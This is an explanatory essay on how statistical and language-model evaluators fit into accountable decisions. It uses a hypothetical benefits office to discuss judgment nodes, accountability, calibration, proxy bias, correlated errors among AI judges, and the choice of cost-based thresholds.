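# Where Algorithmic Models Fit Inside Decisions That People Must Answer For

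## What a judgment node is and who answers for it

Public bodies and companies now use statistical models to help make many decisions about individuals. A court receives a risk score before a bail hearing, a lender scores a loan application, and a benefits agency flags claims that look doubtful. An automated decision system consists of the software, the people who work with it and the procedures that connect them. Some of these systems decide cases without human involvement. According to Busuioc's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), mixed decisions are more common in the public sector, with the algorithm informing a human who makes the final decision.

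When asked who answers for a mixed decision, people usually reply that there must be "a human in the loop". This can mean that some person or institution must answer for the decision, that a person must examine each case, or only that a person must take the last step, such as signing the letter. One of these requirements can easily be met without the others. For example, an agency can defend in court a refusal that no employee read, and an employee can sign a letter without opening the file.

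A hypothetical benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month illustrates the differences. For each claim, a model estimates the probability that the claimant is ineligible. The software recommends refusal when the estimate is above 0.8. This happens for 3,000 claims, and an officer signs every refusal. The other 7,000 claims go on to payment without the officer seeing them.

On paper, then, a person has decided 3,000 cases. How much she decided depends on what was still open when each file reached her.

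### Four functions inside one refusal

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) separates four functions that people tend to lump together as "judgement". Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Huddersfield, wrote it in response to Jev, a commercial model that turns unstructured material into scored decisions for other software to act on. He is concerned that machine scoring may become very cheap while the rest of deciding does not. The table applies his functions to the benefits office.

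| Function | Question | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What is likely to be true, or to happen? | The model puts the probability that a claim is ineligible at 0.87. |
| Evaluation | How does the case measure up against a given criterion? | The software compares 0.87 with 0.8 and marks the claim for refusal. |
| Judgment | Which considerations matter, how do they weigh against each other, and what follows? | Someone decides whether a missing payslip should count against a claimant who was in hospital. |
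| Authorisation | Are the grounds good enough to commit the organisation? | The officer signs, and the refusal becomes the office's decision. |

Evaluation and judgment are the pair most easily confused. Hill argues that a system can apply a criterion perfectly even if no one has shown that it is the right criterion. Similarly, checking that a document contains every required field doesn't establish whether the evidence in it is good. The software in the benefits office compares scores with 0.8 ten thousand times a month and may never make a mistake. But choosing 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.95 is a judgment about how many eligible people the office will turn away to avoid paying ineligible ones. A manager may have made that choice years ago, and it has affected every claim since.

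Evaluation also depends on the information available. If the hospital letter never reached the claimant's electronic record, further scoring of that record will not recover it.

These four functions need not belong to different people. A caseworker with a paper file can perform all of them in one sitting. Hill also notes that prediction can sit inside evaluation, and that a policy can authorise actions in advance. If the head of the benefits office adopted a rule refusing every claim scored above 0.8, she would authorise those refusals on the day she adopted it, and the letters could go out unsigned. Hill offers the scheme as a conceptual synthesis and does not test it, but an investigator can use it to ask four separate questions about who did what.

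### Where the model sits

An older scheme divides the work by stage. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes that designers can automate four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each function can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system.

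Suppose the benefits office automates acquisition with software that collects wage and residence records. The model turns the records into a probability, which is analysis. Selection is shared, since the software proposes refusal and the officer confirms or rejects it. Once she signs, the software sends the letter and closes the claim.

Strictly speaking, the model performs only the analysis stage. A threshold, the score at which the office starts to treat a claim differently, connects the model's output to the selection stage. This threshold is a number in a line of ordinary code. *Impacts of machine learning on work* applies the same four stages to machine learning and treats analysis and selection together as matching an action to a set of input conditions. The two stages also look like one from outside, which helps explain why a claimant would say that "the algorithm refused me".

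Parasuraman and his co-authors add that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to read a file and form her own view now receives a recommendation and decides whether to agree with it. Her task has changed, even if she keeps the same job title and still signs the decision.

Their scheme has no separate place for authorisation, though. Someone could record the exact level of automation at every stage and still not know who committed the office to the refusal or who would have to defend it.

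### The node and the anchor

A judgment node is a point in an automated decision system where an identifiable person or institution settles what to do with a case and answers for it. This is not an established term. The nearest published use is in Yu (2026), in *Judgment Cannot be Outsourced*, a conference paper that treats judgment as a component of a system, where most people would think of it as a talent or a virtue. Yu writes a decision as

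D = f(P, I, R)

Here D is the decision, P is the procedures the system can execute (such as rules, workflows and compliance thresholds), and I is the input signals, drawn from measurable facts. R stands for what Yu calls responsibility anchors, which are traceable points where someone can interrupt, override or reopen the process when something looks wrong. Yu's proposed architecture places R after the layer that computes a provisional decision, as an "interruptible judgment node". In the benefits office, P includes the 0.8 rule, I includes the wage records, and R is the officer, provided she can actually stop a refusal.

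Yu argues that when R drops out and the decision shrinks to D = f(P, I), the organisation becomes less able to undo a decision (Yu uses the engineering term "rollback") or find where an error came in. Nothing visibly breaks, and every decision stays valid under the procedure.

Suppose an employer reports two months of wages under the wrong person's number. The model returns 0.91, the rule recommends refusal, and the letter goes out. With R in place, the claimant's complaint reaches someone with the power to reopen the file, and a log records who let the refusal through and why. Without R, staff check the complaint against the procedure, find that everybody followed it, and close the complaint, so the same mismatch can lead to the same refusal next month.

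Yu gives the example of an urban service platform that handled disputes through subcontractors and judged these subcontractors on whether they closed cases within the reporting cycle. Staff reclassified or redirected cases to meet the target. The backlog on the dashboard shrank while the underlying liabilities grew, and no single decision broke the rules. Yu does not name the platform or give figures for it, and the paper provides no measurements for the indicators it proposes for spotting such drift.

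Yu's proposal is conceptual, with no empirical test. The formula is closer to a list of components than to mathematics, because Yu never specifies f and nobody could calculate a decision from it. Yu also stipulates that judgment is "non-computable" without proving that a machine could not do what R does. The main claim, that organisations cannot outsource judgment without systemic failure, goes far beyond what one anonymous case can support.

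The smaller point is that an organisation can follow its procedure exactly while nobody in it keeps the power to correct a mistake. This seems right to both methodical readers of complaint files and sceptics of the formula. Yu limits the claim by conceding that automation properly replaces people in repeatable work where designers can list the possible cases, and that judgment can also fail, though its advantage is that someone can locate the failure afterwards.

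Other recent papers use related terms for different things. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026), a responsibility anchor is a person or institutional role with formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk in a piece of software. This definition fits the manager who approved the model better than the officer who signs refusals. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) holds that people or institutions must keep authority over a system's purposes and standards, while the machine can take on execution, verification and routine decisions. *LERA* (2026) is stricter, and says that judgment governs a system only if it comes before execution and the system cannot bypass it.

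These last two proposals can give opposite answers for the benefits office. Suppose the software sent all 3,000 refusals by itself, under standards that a board sets, checks and revises. That could satisfy *The Ineliminable Anchor*, but it would fail the test in *LERA* because no judgment would be made between the score and the letter. The proposals differ on whether it is enough for someone to have authority over the rules, or whether someone must also judge each case.

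A compulsory signature does not show that the signer exercised judgment. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical engineering, defines a class of work that can leave the organisation only through the recorded act of an identified, authorised person. It states that this guarantees human authority but not that the human is correct. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as a rubber stamp. The benefits office may be such a system, since one officer signing 3,000 refusals in 160 working hours would have just over three minutes for each, including the time it takes to open the file. She is a judgment node if she can read the evidence, disagree with the recommendation and have her decision stand. If she cannot, the judgment is made somewhere else, even though she signs.

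A judgment node can also be real but cover only some of the cases. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) traces a hiring process in which software ranks the applicants and people interview those near the top. The hiring manager's choice among the finalists is a human judgment, but applicants below the cut-off are eliminated without anyone seeing them. In the benefits office, the officer doesn't see the approved claims. She can reverse a wrong refusal, but she will never catch an ineligible claim among the 7,000 that go to payment. For those claims, the only possible judgment node is whoever set the threshold and still has to defend it.

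### Accountability, blame and liability

"Answering for" a decision has a fairly exact meaning in public administration research. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum a court, a parliament, an audit office, an ombudsman, a professional tribunal or, less formally, the press.

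Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability because without it an actor merely provides information. The forum does not have to punish anyone. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without formal power to sanction.

The definition excludes several things often mistaken for accountability. If the benefits office published its refusal rates, that would be transparency, which helps a forum but does not oblige anyone to answer to one. If the ministry ordered the office to refuse fewer claims, that would be control, because nobody would have explained or justified anything. Accountability concerns past conduct, although officials who expect to be questioned often act differently beforehand.

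Busuioc applies the definition to public-sector algorithms and argues that the account given to a forum of a mixed decision must cover both how the model reached its output and how that output affected the human decision. For a refusal at a score of 0.91, the office would have to explain how the model produced that score and how the officer used it.

Three other ideas are closely related to accountability, and the misfiled wages show how they differ. Causal responsibility is how much difference someone's conduct made to the outcome. The employer's payroll clerk has some of it, and so may the model's developer, the manager who chose 0.8 and the officer who signed. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. The officer might deserve blame if she noticed the mismatch and signed anyway, but little or none if her screen showed only the score. Liability is a legal duty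 to compensate or be penalised for harm, and it depends on the jurisdiction. Liability imposed by a court is one consequence an accountable party may face, but a minister who must explain a scandal to parliament is accountable even if nobody owes damages.

Philosophers disagree about whether accountability requires moral responsibility. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes a prominent view that people can be accountable only for things they are also responsible for. It also reports the opposing view of Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an early study of accountability and computers. She holds that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did without being responsible for it. Nissenbaum's view fits institutional decisions better. The head of the benefits office has to answer for the misfiled wages even though she never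 saw the claim and did nothing wrong that month.

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, also in Lechterman's account, go further and allow that an artificial agent can itself be accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Their view keeps the consequences in Bovens's definition but drops most of the rest. Deleting the model would not explain to the claimant why it scored her at 0.91, and a tribunal could not usefully question a deleted model. Busuioc places the responsibility with the people who build, buy and use such systems, so a forum has someone to question.

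It also matters whom the accountable party answers to. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which Grant and Keohane found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but highly unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the benefits office could send the ministry a flawless monthly report on its 3,000 refusals while a refused claimant had nobody to ask about her own case.

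Forums also have to decide which actor to call to account, because many people contribute to an organisation's conduct. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands" and describes four strategies. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, so it doesn't have to identify the individuals at fault. It can start with the person at the top and let blame pass down the chain of command. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair outside small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate strategy.

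In the benefits office, the officer's name is on every refusal, so she is the easiest person to find. But if she had three minutes and a score to work with, anyone tracing who actually shaped the decision would soon reach the people who chose the threshold and set her workload. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns organisations not to add a human to a decision process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Hill argues that making a person formally accountable offers limited assurance if she cannot see the grounds that matter or cannot intervene effectively.

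## How a model evaluates a case

Before a model can score a benefits claim, people decide what the claim's record will contain and what the model should estimate, and a developer fits the model to old claims. The arithmetic that follows is quick and usually correct, so when an evaluation goes wrong, the earlier choices are a good place to look.

### From a claim to a score

A model uses only the fields of a record. In the benefits office, these might be last quarter's wages, length of residence, household size and whether each required document has arrived. Information that appears only on a scanned page in the file does not affect the score.

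The office also needs a target, which is the quantity the model estimates. The office wants to know whether the claimant is legally entitled to the money. No database records this directly, so the developer chooses a measurable stand-in, called a proxy, such as whether an investigator ruled the claim ineligible. The proxy will be close if investigators look carefully at every kind of claim. If they mostly pursue self-employed claimants because those cases are easier to win, the target partly measures which claimants were investigated.

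The developer then fits the model to past claims for which the office has both a record and a ruling. In logistic regression, a common and fairly simple method, the software multiplies each field by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the fields and the b's are the weights. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that bring its probabilities as close as possible to investigators' past rulings. The model then scores a new claim with the same calculation, in which a sum of z = 1.9 gives a score of 0.87. More complex models replace the weighted sum with a calculation that is harder to interpret, but they still need a record, a target and past cases.

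Fitting the model does not test whether the target was a sensible choice. The software uses the investigators' rulings as the correct answers, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

### Calibration

A score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated. For example, about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 should turn out to be ineligible. To check this, the office groups claims with similar scores and counts how many in each group turned out to be ineligible.

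Even when a calibrated model works as intended, it produces wrong refusals at a rate the office can calculate beforehand. A score of 0.9 means that one in ten claims with that score is eligible. If the 3,000 claims above the refusal threshold have an average score of 0.9, about 300 of them come from people who are entitled to the money.

The office needs scores that are calibrated and also vary from claim to claim. If 30% of all claims are ineligible, a model that gives every claim a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the office tell any two claims apart.

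Calibration also does not guarantee that different groups suffer errors at the same rate. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Narayanan (2025) recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the news organisation ProPublica found the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. A false positive is a defendant flagged as high risk who did not go on to reoffend. Yet COMPAS is calibrated. An invented example with 100 claims from each of two groups shows how both can be true.

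| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored 0.9 | 50 (45 ineligible, 5 eligible) | 20 (18 ineligible, 2 eligible) |
| Claims scored 0.2 | 50 (10 ineligible, 40 eligible) | 80 (16 ineligible, 64 eligible) |
| Eligible claimants who get the high score | 5 of 45, or 11% | 2 of 66, or 3% |

Each score means the same thing in both groups, so the model is calibrated for each. But group A has more ineligible claims, which puts more of its members in the high band, including more of its eligible members. An honest claimant in group A is over three times as likely to face refusal as one in the other group. Narayanan thinks unequal error rates are worth measuring, but only as a warning that the wider decision process may be discriminatory. He rejects using any fairness statistic as a constraint on a system.

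### Formulas against experts

A fitted formula has some advantages over an officer's unaided estimate. It gives the same record the same score every time, its weights come from more past cases than anyone could remember, and the office can count its errors. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether these advantages matter in practice. They call it clinical prediction when a person weighs the facts in their head, and statistical or mechanical prediction when a fixed procedure combines them.

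Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison back to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

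Later studies gave the experts more information. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They did about as well as the equation for female students and worse for male students. In 1941 Wittman had tested a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, against 52% for the psychiatric staff. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, so a formula can use experts' observations without relying on the experts to combine them.

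Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 such studies. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after a later correction turned one apparent win for the clinicians into a tie. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons. They counted a study for one side only when the gap was large enough to matter, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reported the full meta-analysis, which pooled the studies statistically. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and it substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

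A separate review of mental health practitioners, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), pooled 67 studies and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. That phrase fairly describes the whole literature, in which formulas are rarely less accurate than human judgment, but a large share of studies find the two about equal. In those cases, Grove and Meehl favor the formula because it costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision.

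Meehl was defending a thesis he had held for forty years, so the choice of studies deserves scrutiny. If anything, it seems to have favoured the clinicians. The formula never had more information than the clinician, and in most studies it had less. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to the result. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no evident feature in common, so they give an organisation no basis for reserving a particular kind of case for experts.

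People often object that statistics describe groups, whereas a decision concerns one person. The defendant in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case described in Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), complained that the COMPAS tool relied on data about other people's reoffending. The court replied that the tool only gave the judge "more complete information". Grove and Meehl answer the objection by arguing that a patient who asks how often an operation works would not accept being told that she is unique and that percentages are irrelevant.

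They concede that the probability attached to a person depends on which group the analyst compares them with. Two calibrated models could give the same claimant 0.6 and 0.85 because one uses only her wages and the other also uses her length of residence, so neither number is her one true probability.

All this evidence concerns formulas that someone checked against outcomes, so Meehl's studies don't support an unchecked product just because it also produces its scores mechanically. Grove and Meehl thought such checks were simple enough for a supervised clerk, who would only have to tally hits and misses. Much of the hiring software now on sale has not had even this basic check. Narayanan reports that vendors advertise audits for bias, but that as far as he knows none has allowed an independent audit of whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that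 scores video interviews, the same video received a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate.

### When the arithmetic is right and the evaluation is wrong

A model can also pass every check against its target and still mislead if the target is a poor proxy. The standard example comes from American health systems, which use commercial software to find patients who need extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which estimated how much a patient's care would cost and treated high cost as a sign of high need. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

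The software predicted cost equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a study of biased health data. But White patients had better access to care and were more likely to seek treatment, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, so their care cost more than that of equally sick patients from racial minorities. If two patients have the same five chronic conditions, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other costs $6,000 because she can rarely get an appointment, a perfect prediction of cost will put the second patient lower on the list.

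*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that ordinary validation would probably have approved the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Cost data could not show whether use of care was the same as need, so someone had to raise that question separately.

Obermeyer's team later changed the target and developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The article notes that the original findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The exact percentages may therefore not hold elsewhere, but any system that equates spending with need can make the same error wherever access to care is unequal.

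Evaluation can also fail because the deciding fact isn't in the record, as with the missing hospital letter. Solove and Matsumi argue that turning a life into quantifiable data keeps what people did but tends to lose why they did it. The claimant in hospital therefore gets the same score as someone hiding income.

Their essay offers an argument without measurements, and Sarbin's study is evidence against it. His counsellors had the interview and the eight-page form, yet their predictions were no more accurate than those based on two numbers. The essay and Sarbin's finding can both be right, however, because the studies compare average accuracy over many cases. A rare fact that decides one claimant's case barely changes the average, and if it seldom appears in past records, the developer cannot fit a reliable weight to it. Collecting more information about everyone may therefore add little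 to accuracy, even though one document would reverse a particular refusal.

A third problem is that an organisation's own decisions determine which outcomes it learns. A lender learns whether people repay only if it grants them loans, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them. Burgess's study covered only men whom the board had paroled, so it could not show how the others would have behaved.

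Of the benefits office's 3,000 refusals a month, about 300 are wrong. Suppose 60 of those claimants appeal and win, while the other 240 give up. The office's files now show 60 mistakes in 3,000, an error rate of 2%, when the true rate is 10%. If the developer refits the model and counts every unchallenged refusal as correct, 98% of such claims will appear ineligible, and their scores will rise. In a calibration check on the same files, claims with an average score of 0.9 would seem to be ineligible 98% of the time, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the model was too lenient.

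The office could avoid this by fully investigating a random sample of claims at every score, whether it had paid or refused them. It would have to pay for investigations that no individual case seemed to need, but without them it has no sound way to tell whether its scores are calibrated.

### Language models as evaluators

The models described so far are fitted to past outcomes for one task. A language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text, can check a document against a written criterion without being fitted to that task. The benefits office could ask one whether a hospital letter accounts for a missing payslip. Researchers call a language model used this way a "judge", although its task is evaluation.

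Recent results on single evaluators are mixed. Hill cites work by Addis and colleagues (2026), who had ChatGPT repeatedly rate human creative work. Its ratings were about as consistent as those of human experts but differed systematically in level and spread. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the evaluator is no more capable than the model it is checking, no statistical correction can cut the need for trustworthy human-checked answers by more than half.

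One option is to ask several models and take the majority answer. This should work well if each model is right more often than not and the models make their mistakes independently. Kohli tested whether the mistakes are independent, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, each model classified pairs of statements by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In another, it chose between two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the majority label as the correct answer.

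For each model, Kohli listed the items it got wrong and then measured how strongly those errors were correlated for all 36 pairs of models. A formula from survey sampling turns the average correlation r into a number of effective votes for a panel of k models:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine models would count as nine votes if their errors were unrelated (r = 0) and as one vote if their errors were identical (r = 1). On the main dataset r was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. As the panel grows, the count levels off at 1/r, so even a very large panel with the main dataset's average correlation could not exceed about 2.6 votes.

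Kohli also simulated how the panel would have done if the models had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time on the main dataset. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as its best member at 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best single model clearly beat the panel, though nobody could have picked that model without already having the answers. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

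Rewording the instructions hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Among better ways of counting the votes, the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

Kohli warns that results could differ on open-ended work, since every task had a short list of permitted answers. The majority label is also a questionable standard for ambiguous items, where nine models marked wrong together may share a defensible reading. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, though, because Kohli found 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, a set of paired responses with fixed correct answers.

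Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so three models from three companies were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Ten evaluators built from smaller, openly available models were much less accurate, but their errors were less correlated, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 votes.

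Choosing a panel by its effective votes alone would be a mistake, because they indicate how much weight its agreement deserves as evidence, not how accurate it is. Hossain and colleagues also assembled a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models, which reached 3.83 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time by majority. The three strong models had only 1.41 effective votes between them but were right 93.3% of the time. When Hossain and colleagues compared pairs of systems, counting every vote as independent made one side look significantly better in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference.

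Neither study tested decisions about people, so they don't establish how many effective votes five models would supply on a hospital letter. But a benefits office that bought such a panel would have good reason to measure its shared errors on cases with known answers before treating a unanimous result as five independent opinions.

### If evaluation becomes cheap

Hill expects that falling prices could lead organisations to evaluate far more than they do now. He borrows the idea from William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist after whom the Jev model is named. Jevons observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption, because the lower cost makes new uses worthwhile. Hill's version applies when machine evaluation becomes much cheaper and faster, organisations have many things they would like to check but can't currently afford to, and the other costs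 don't outweigh the savings.

A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might then check all of them, or test a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. It might evaluate drafts as well as finished work, and use one model to check another's output. In the benefits office, software that used to score each claim once could rescore every current claimant each night.

Hill presents this as a hypothesis, and no one has tested it. The price reductions that prompted it come from the vendor's own figures. He also lists circumstances in which it would fail, for example if extra checks proved to be worth little, the law restricted automation or people did not trust the evaluator. Running the model is only part of the cost, since someone has to assemble the evidence, write the criteria and deal with the exceptions.

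Those exceptions could leave people with more work. Suppose the office now checks 1,000 claims a month and refers 10% of them, or 100, to an officer. If it checked all 10,000 and referred only 3%, the officer would receive 300. Hill says this increase is a deduction and that better automation might reduce the load instead.

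## How scores become actions or referrals to a person

Suppose the benefits office's model gives a claim a score of 0.85, and the model is well calibrated, so about 85% of claims with that score are ineligible. To decide what to do with the claim, the office must also judge how bad each possible mistake would be, which the model does not estimate. One manager might refuse the claim because it is probably ineligible. Another might agree that it is probably ineligible but pay it anyway, because she thinks leaving an entitled family without money is far worse than paying someone who isn't entitled.

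### Judgment as working out payoffs

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), builds an economic theory around this gap. In the textbook account of choice under uncertainty, a decision maker picks an action x, and the payoff u(x, θ) depends on the true state of the world, θ. She already knows u, and a prediction gives her a better idea of θ. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb drop the assumption that she knows u. They use "judgment" for the work of finding out u, meaning how good or bad each action would be in each state. This is narrower than judgment in Hill's sense, which also covers deciding which considerations matter, so "payoff judgment" is a clearer name for it.

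Agrawal and colleagues first give the example of a bank checking a card transaction. The bank would refuse a transaction it knew was fraudulent and approve one it knew was legitimate. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and by approving a fraud. In radiology, a machine might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Someone still has to work out the value of doing a biopsy and of doing nothing in each case. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist is the best person to do this or whether someone later in the process should.

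In their basic model, the decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that may turn out well or badly in each state. Judging the payoff of the risky action takes time. If the safe action is the default and nobody exercises judgment, even a perfect prediction of the state has no value, because the decision maker still doesn't know whether the risky action pays off in that state and so still takes the safe one.

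Prediction also saves effort, because the decision-maker only has to think through the state the machine predicts. Prediction and judgment therefore usually make each other more valuable. They become substitutes when judgment is so quick that she would have worked through both states anyway.

In their model, the economists assume without proof that only people can do payoff judgment. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe how this assumption might weaken. Each time a person steps in because the machine missed a cost, the intervention becomes data, and with enough data the machine could predict when people would step in. They expect this to work badly for rare events and where privacy prevents access to data. Workers training their own replacements also have a reason to sabotage the process.

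### From payoffs to a threshold

Suppose the office decides that wrongly refusing an eligible claimant is four times as bad as wrongly paying an ineligible one. It gives these mistakes costs of 4 and 1, and counts correct decisions as costing nothing. If p is the probability that a claim is ineligible, a refusal is wrong with probability 1 − p and a payment is wrong with probability p:

expected cost of refusing = 4(1 − p)

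expected cost of paying = p

Refusing has the lower expected loss when 4(1 − p) < p, or p > 0.8. The office's existing threshold is therefore correct if a wrong refusal is 4 times as bad as a wrong approval. If it is k times as bad, the threshold is k / (k + 1), so a ratio of 9 to 1 gives 0.9.

Raising the threshold slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9, can affect many claims. Suppose that 1,400 of the 3,000 claims above the old threshold score between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.85. About 1,190 of those 1,400 are ineligible and 210 are eligible.

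| Cost ratio | Cost of refusing all 1,400 | Cost of paying all 1,400 | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 210 × 4 = 840 | 1,190 × 1 = 1,190 | Refuse |
| 9 to 1 | 210 × 9 = 1,890 | 1,190 × 1 = 1,190 | Pay |

The model, the records and the scores are the same in both rows, yet 1,400 people a month get a different answer.

The calculation also works in reverse, from a threshold to the relative harm of the two errors. A threshold of 0.95 implies that a wrong refusal is 19 times as bad as a wrong payment, and 0.5 implies that they are equally bad. A manager who picked 0.8 because it was a round number committed the office to treating a wrong refusal as 4 times as bad as a wrong payment, even if she never considered the ratio.

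The threshold depends on whose losses the office counts. A wrong payment comes out of the office's budget, while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the claimant and may cost the office nothing if she does not appeal. An office that considered only its own losses might value a wrong refusal at 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one third. The harm from a wrong refusal also varies between claimants, since a month without benefits is worse for someone facing eviction than for someone with savings. A single threshold does not account for this difference, but it treats equal scores equally and outsiders can check it.

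*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) provides real figures for this kind of trade-off. The study covered 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals in one American health system, where doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score for such patients, runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine characteristics, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. About 42% of the patients had an outcome that justified admission: they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 patients.

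| Rule | Admitted | Needed admission but sent home | Admitted without needing it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 860 | 4 | 440 | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 880 | 4 | 470 | 53% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 800 | 8 | 390 | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 730 | 13 | 330 | 66% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 400 | 110 | 90 | 79% |

Of every 1,000 patients, the most accurate rule, a cut-off of 7, sends home about 110 who needed a hospital bed. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so anyone who picks this rule is treating a missed patient as no worse than an unnecessary admission. Compared with a cut-off of 1, it avoids about 300 unnecessary admissions but misses about 105 more patients. It is therefore better only if a missed patient is less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission. American and international guidelines treat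 only patients scoring 0 or 1 as safe to send home, which suggests that their writers give missed patients much more weight.

### Sending a case to a person

Besides paying or refusing a claim, the office can defer it to a person for review. Suppose a review carries a loss of 0.3 on the same scale and the reviewer is always right. Paying then has a lower expected loss than review when p is below 0.3, and refusing does when 4(1 − p) < 0.3, which means p is above 0.925. The office should therefore automatically pay claims with p below 0.3 and refuse those with p above 0.925, and refer the rest to the reviewer.

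This is a version of Chow's reject rule. The engineer C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters, and under his rule the machine left an image unclassified when no character was likely enough. The cut-off depended on how bad it was to leave an image unclassified compared with making a mistake.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the officer gets a fraction e of both eligible and ineligible claims wrong, whatever their score, a referral has an expected cost of

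0.3 + e × [4(1 − p) + p]

and fewer claims are worth referring.

| Reviewer's error rate | Scores worth referring |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 to 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.54 to 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| Above about 31% | None |

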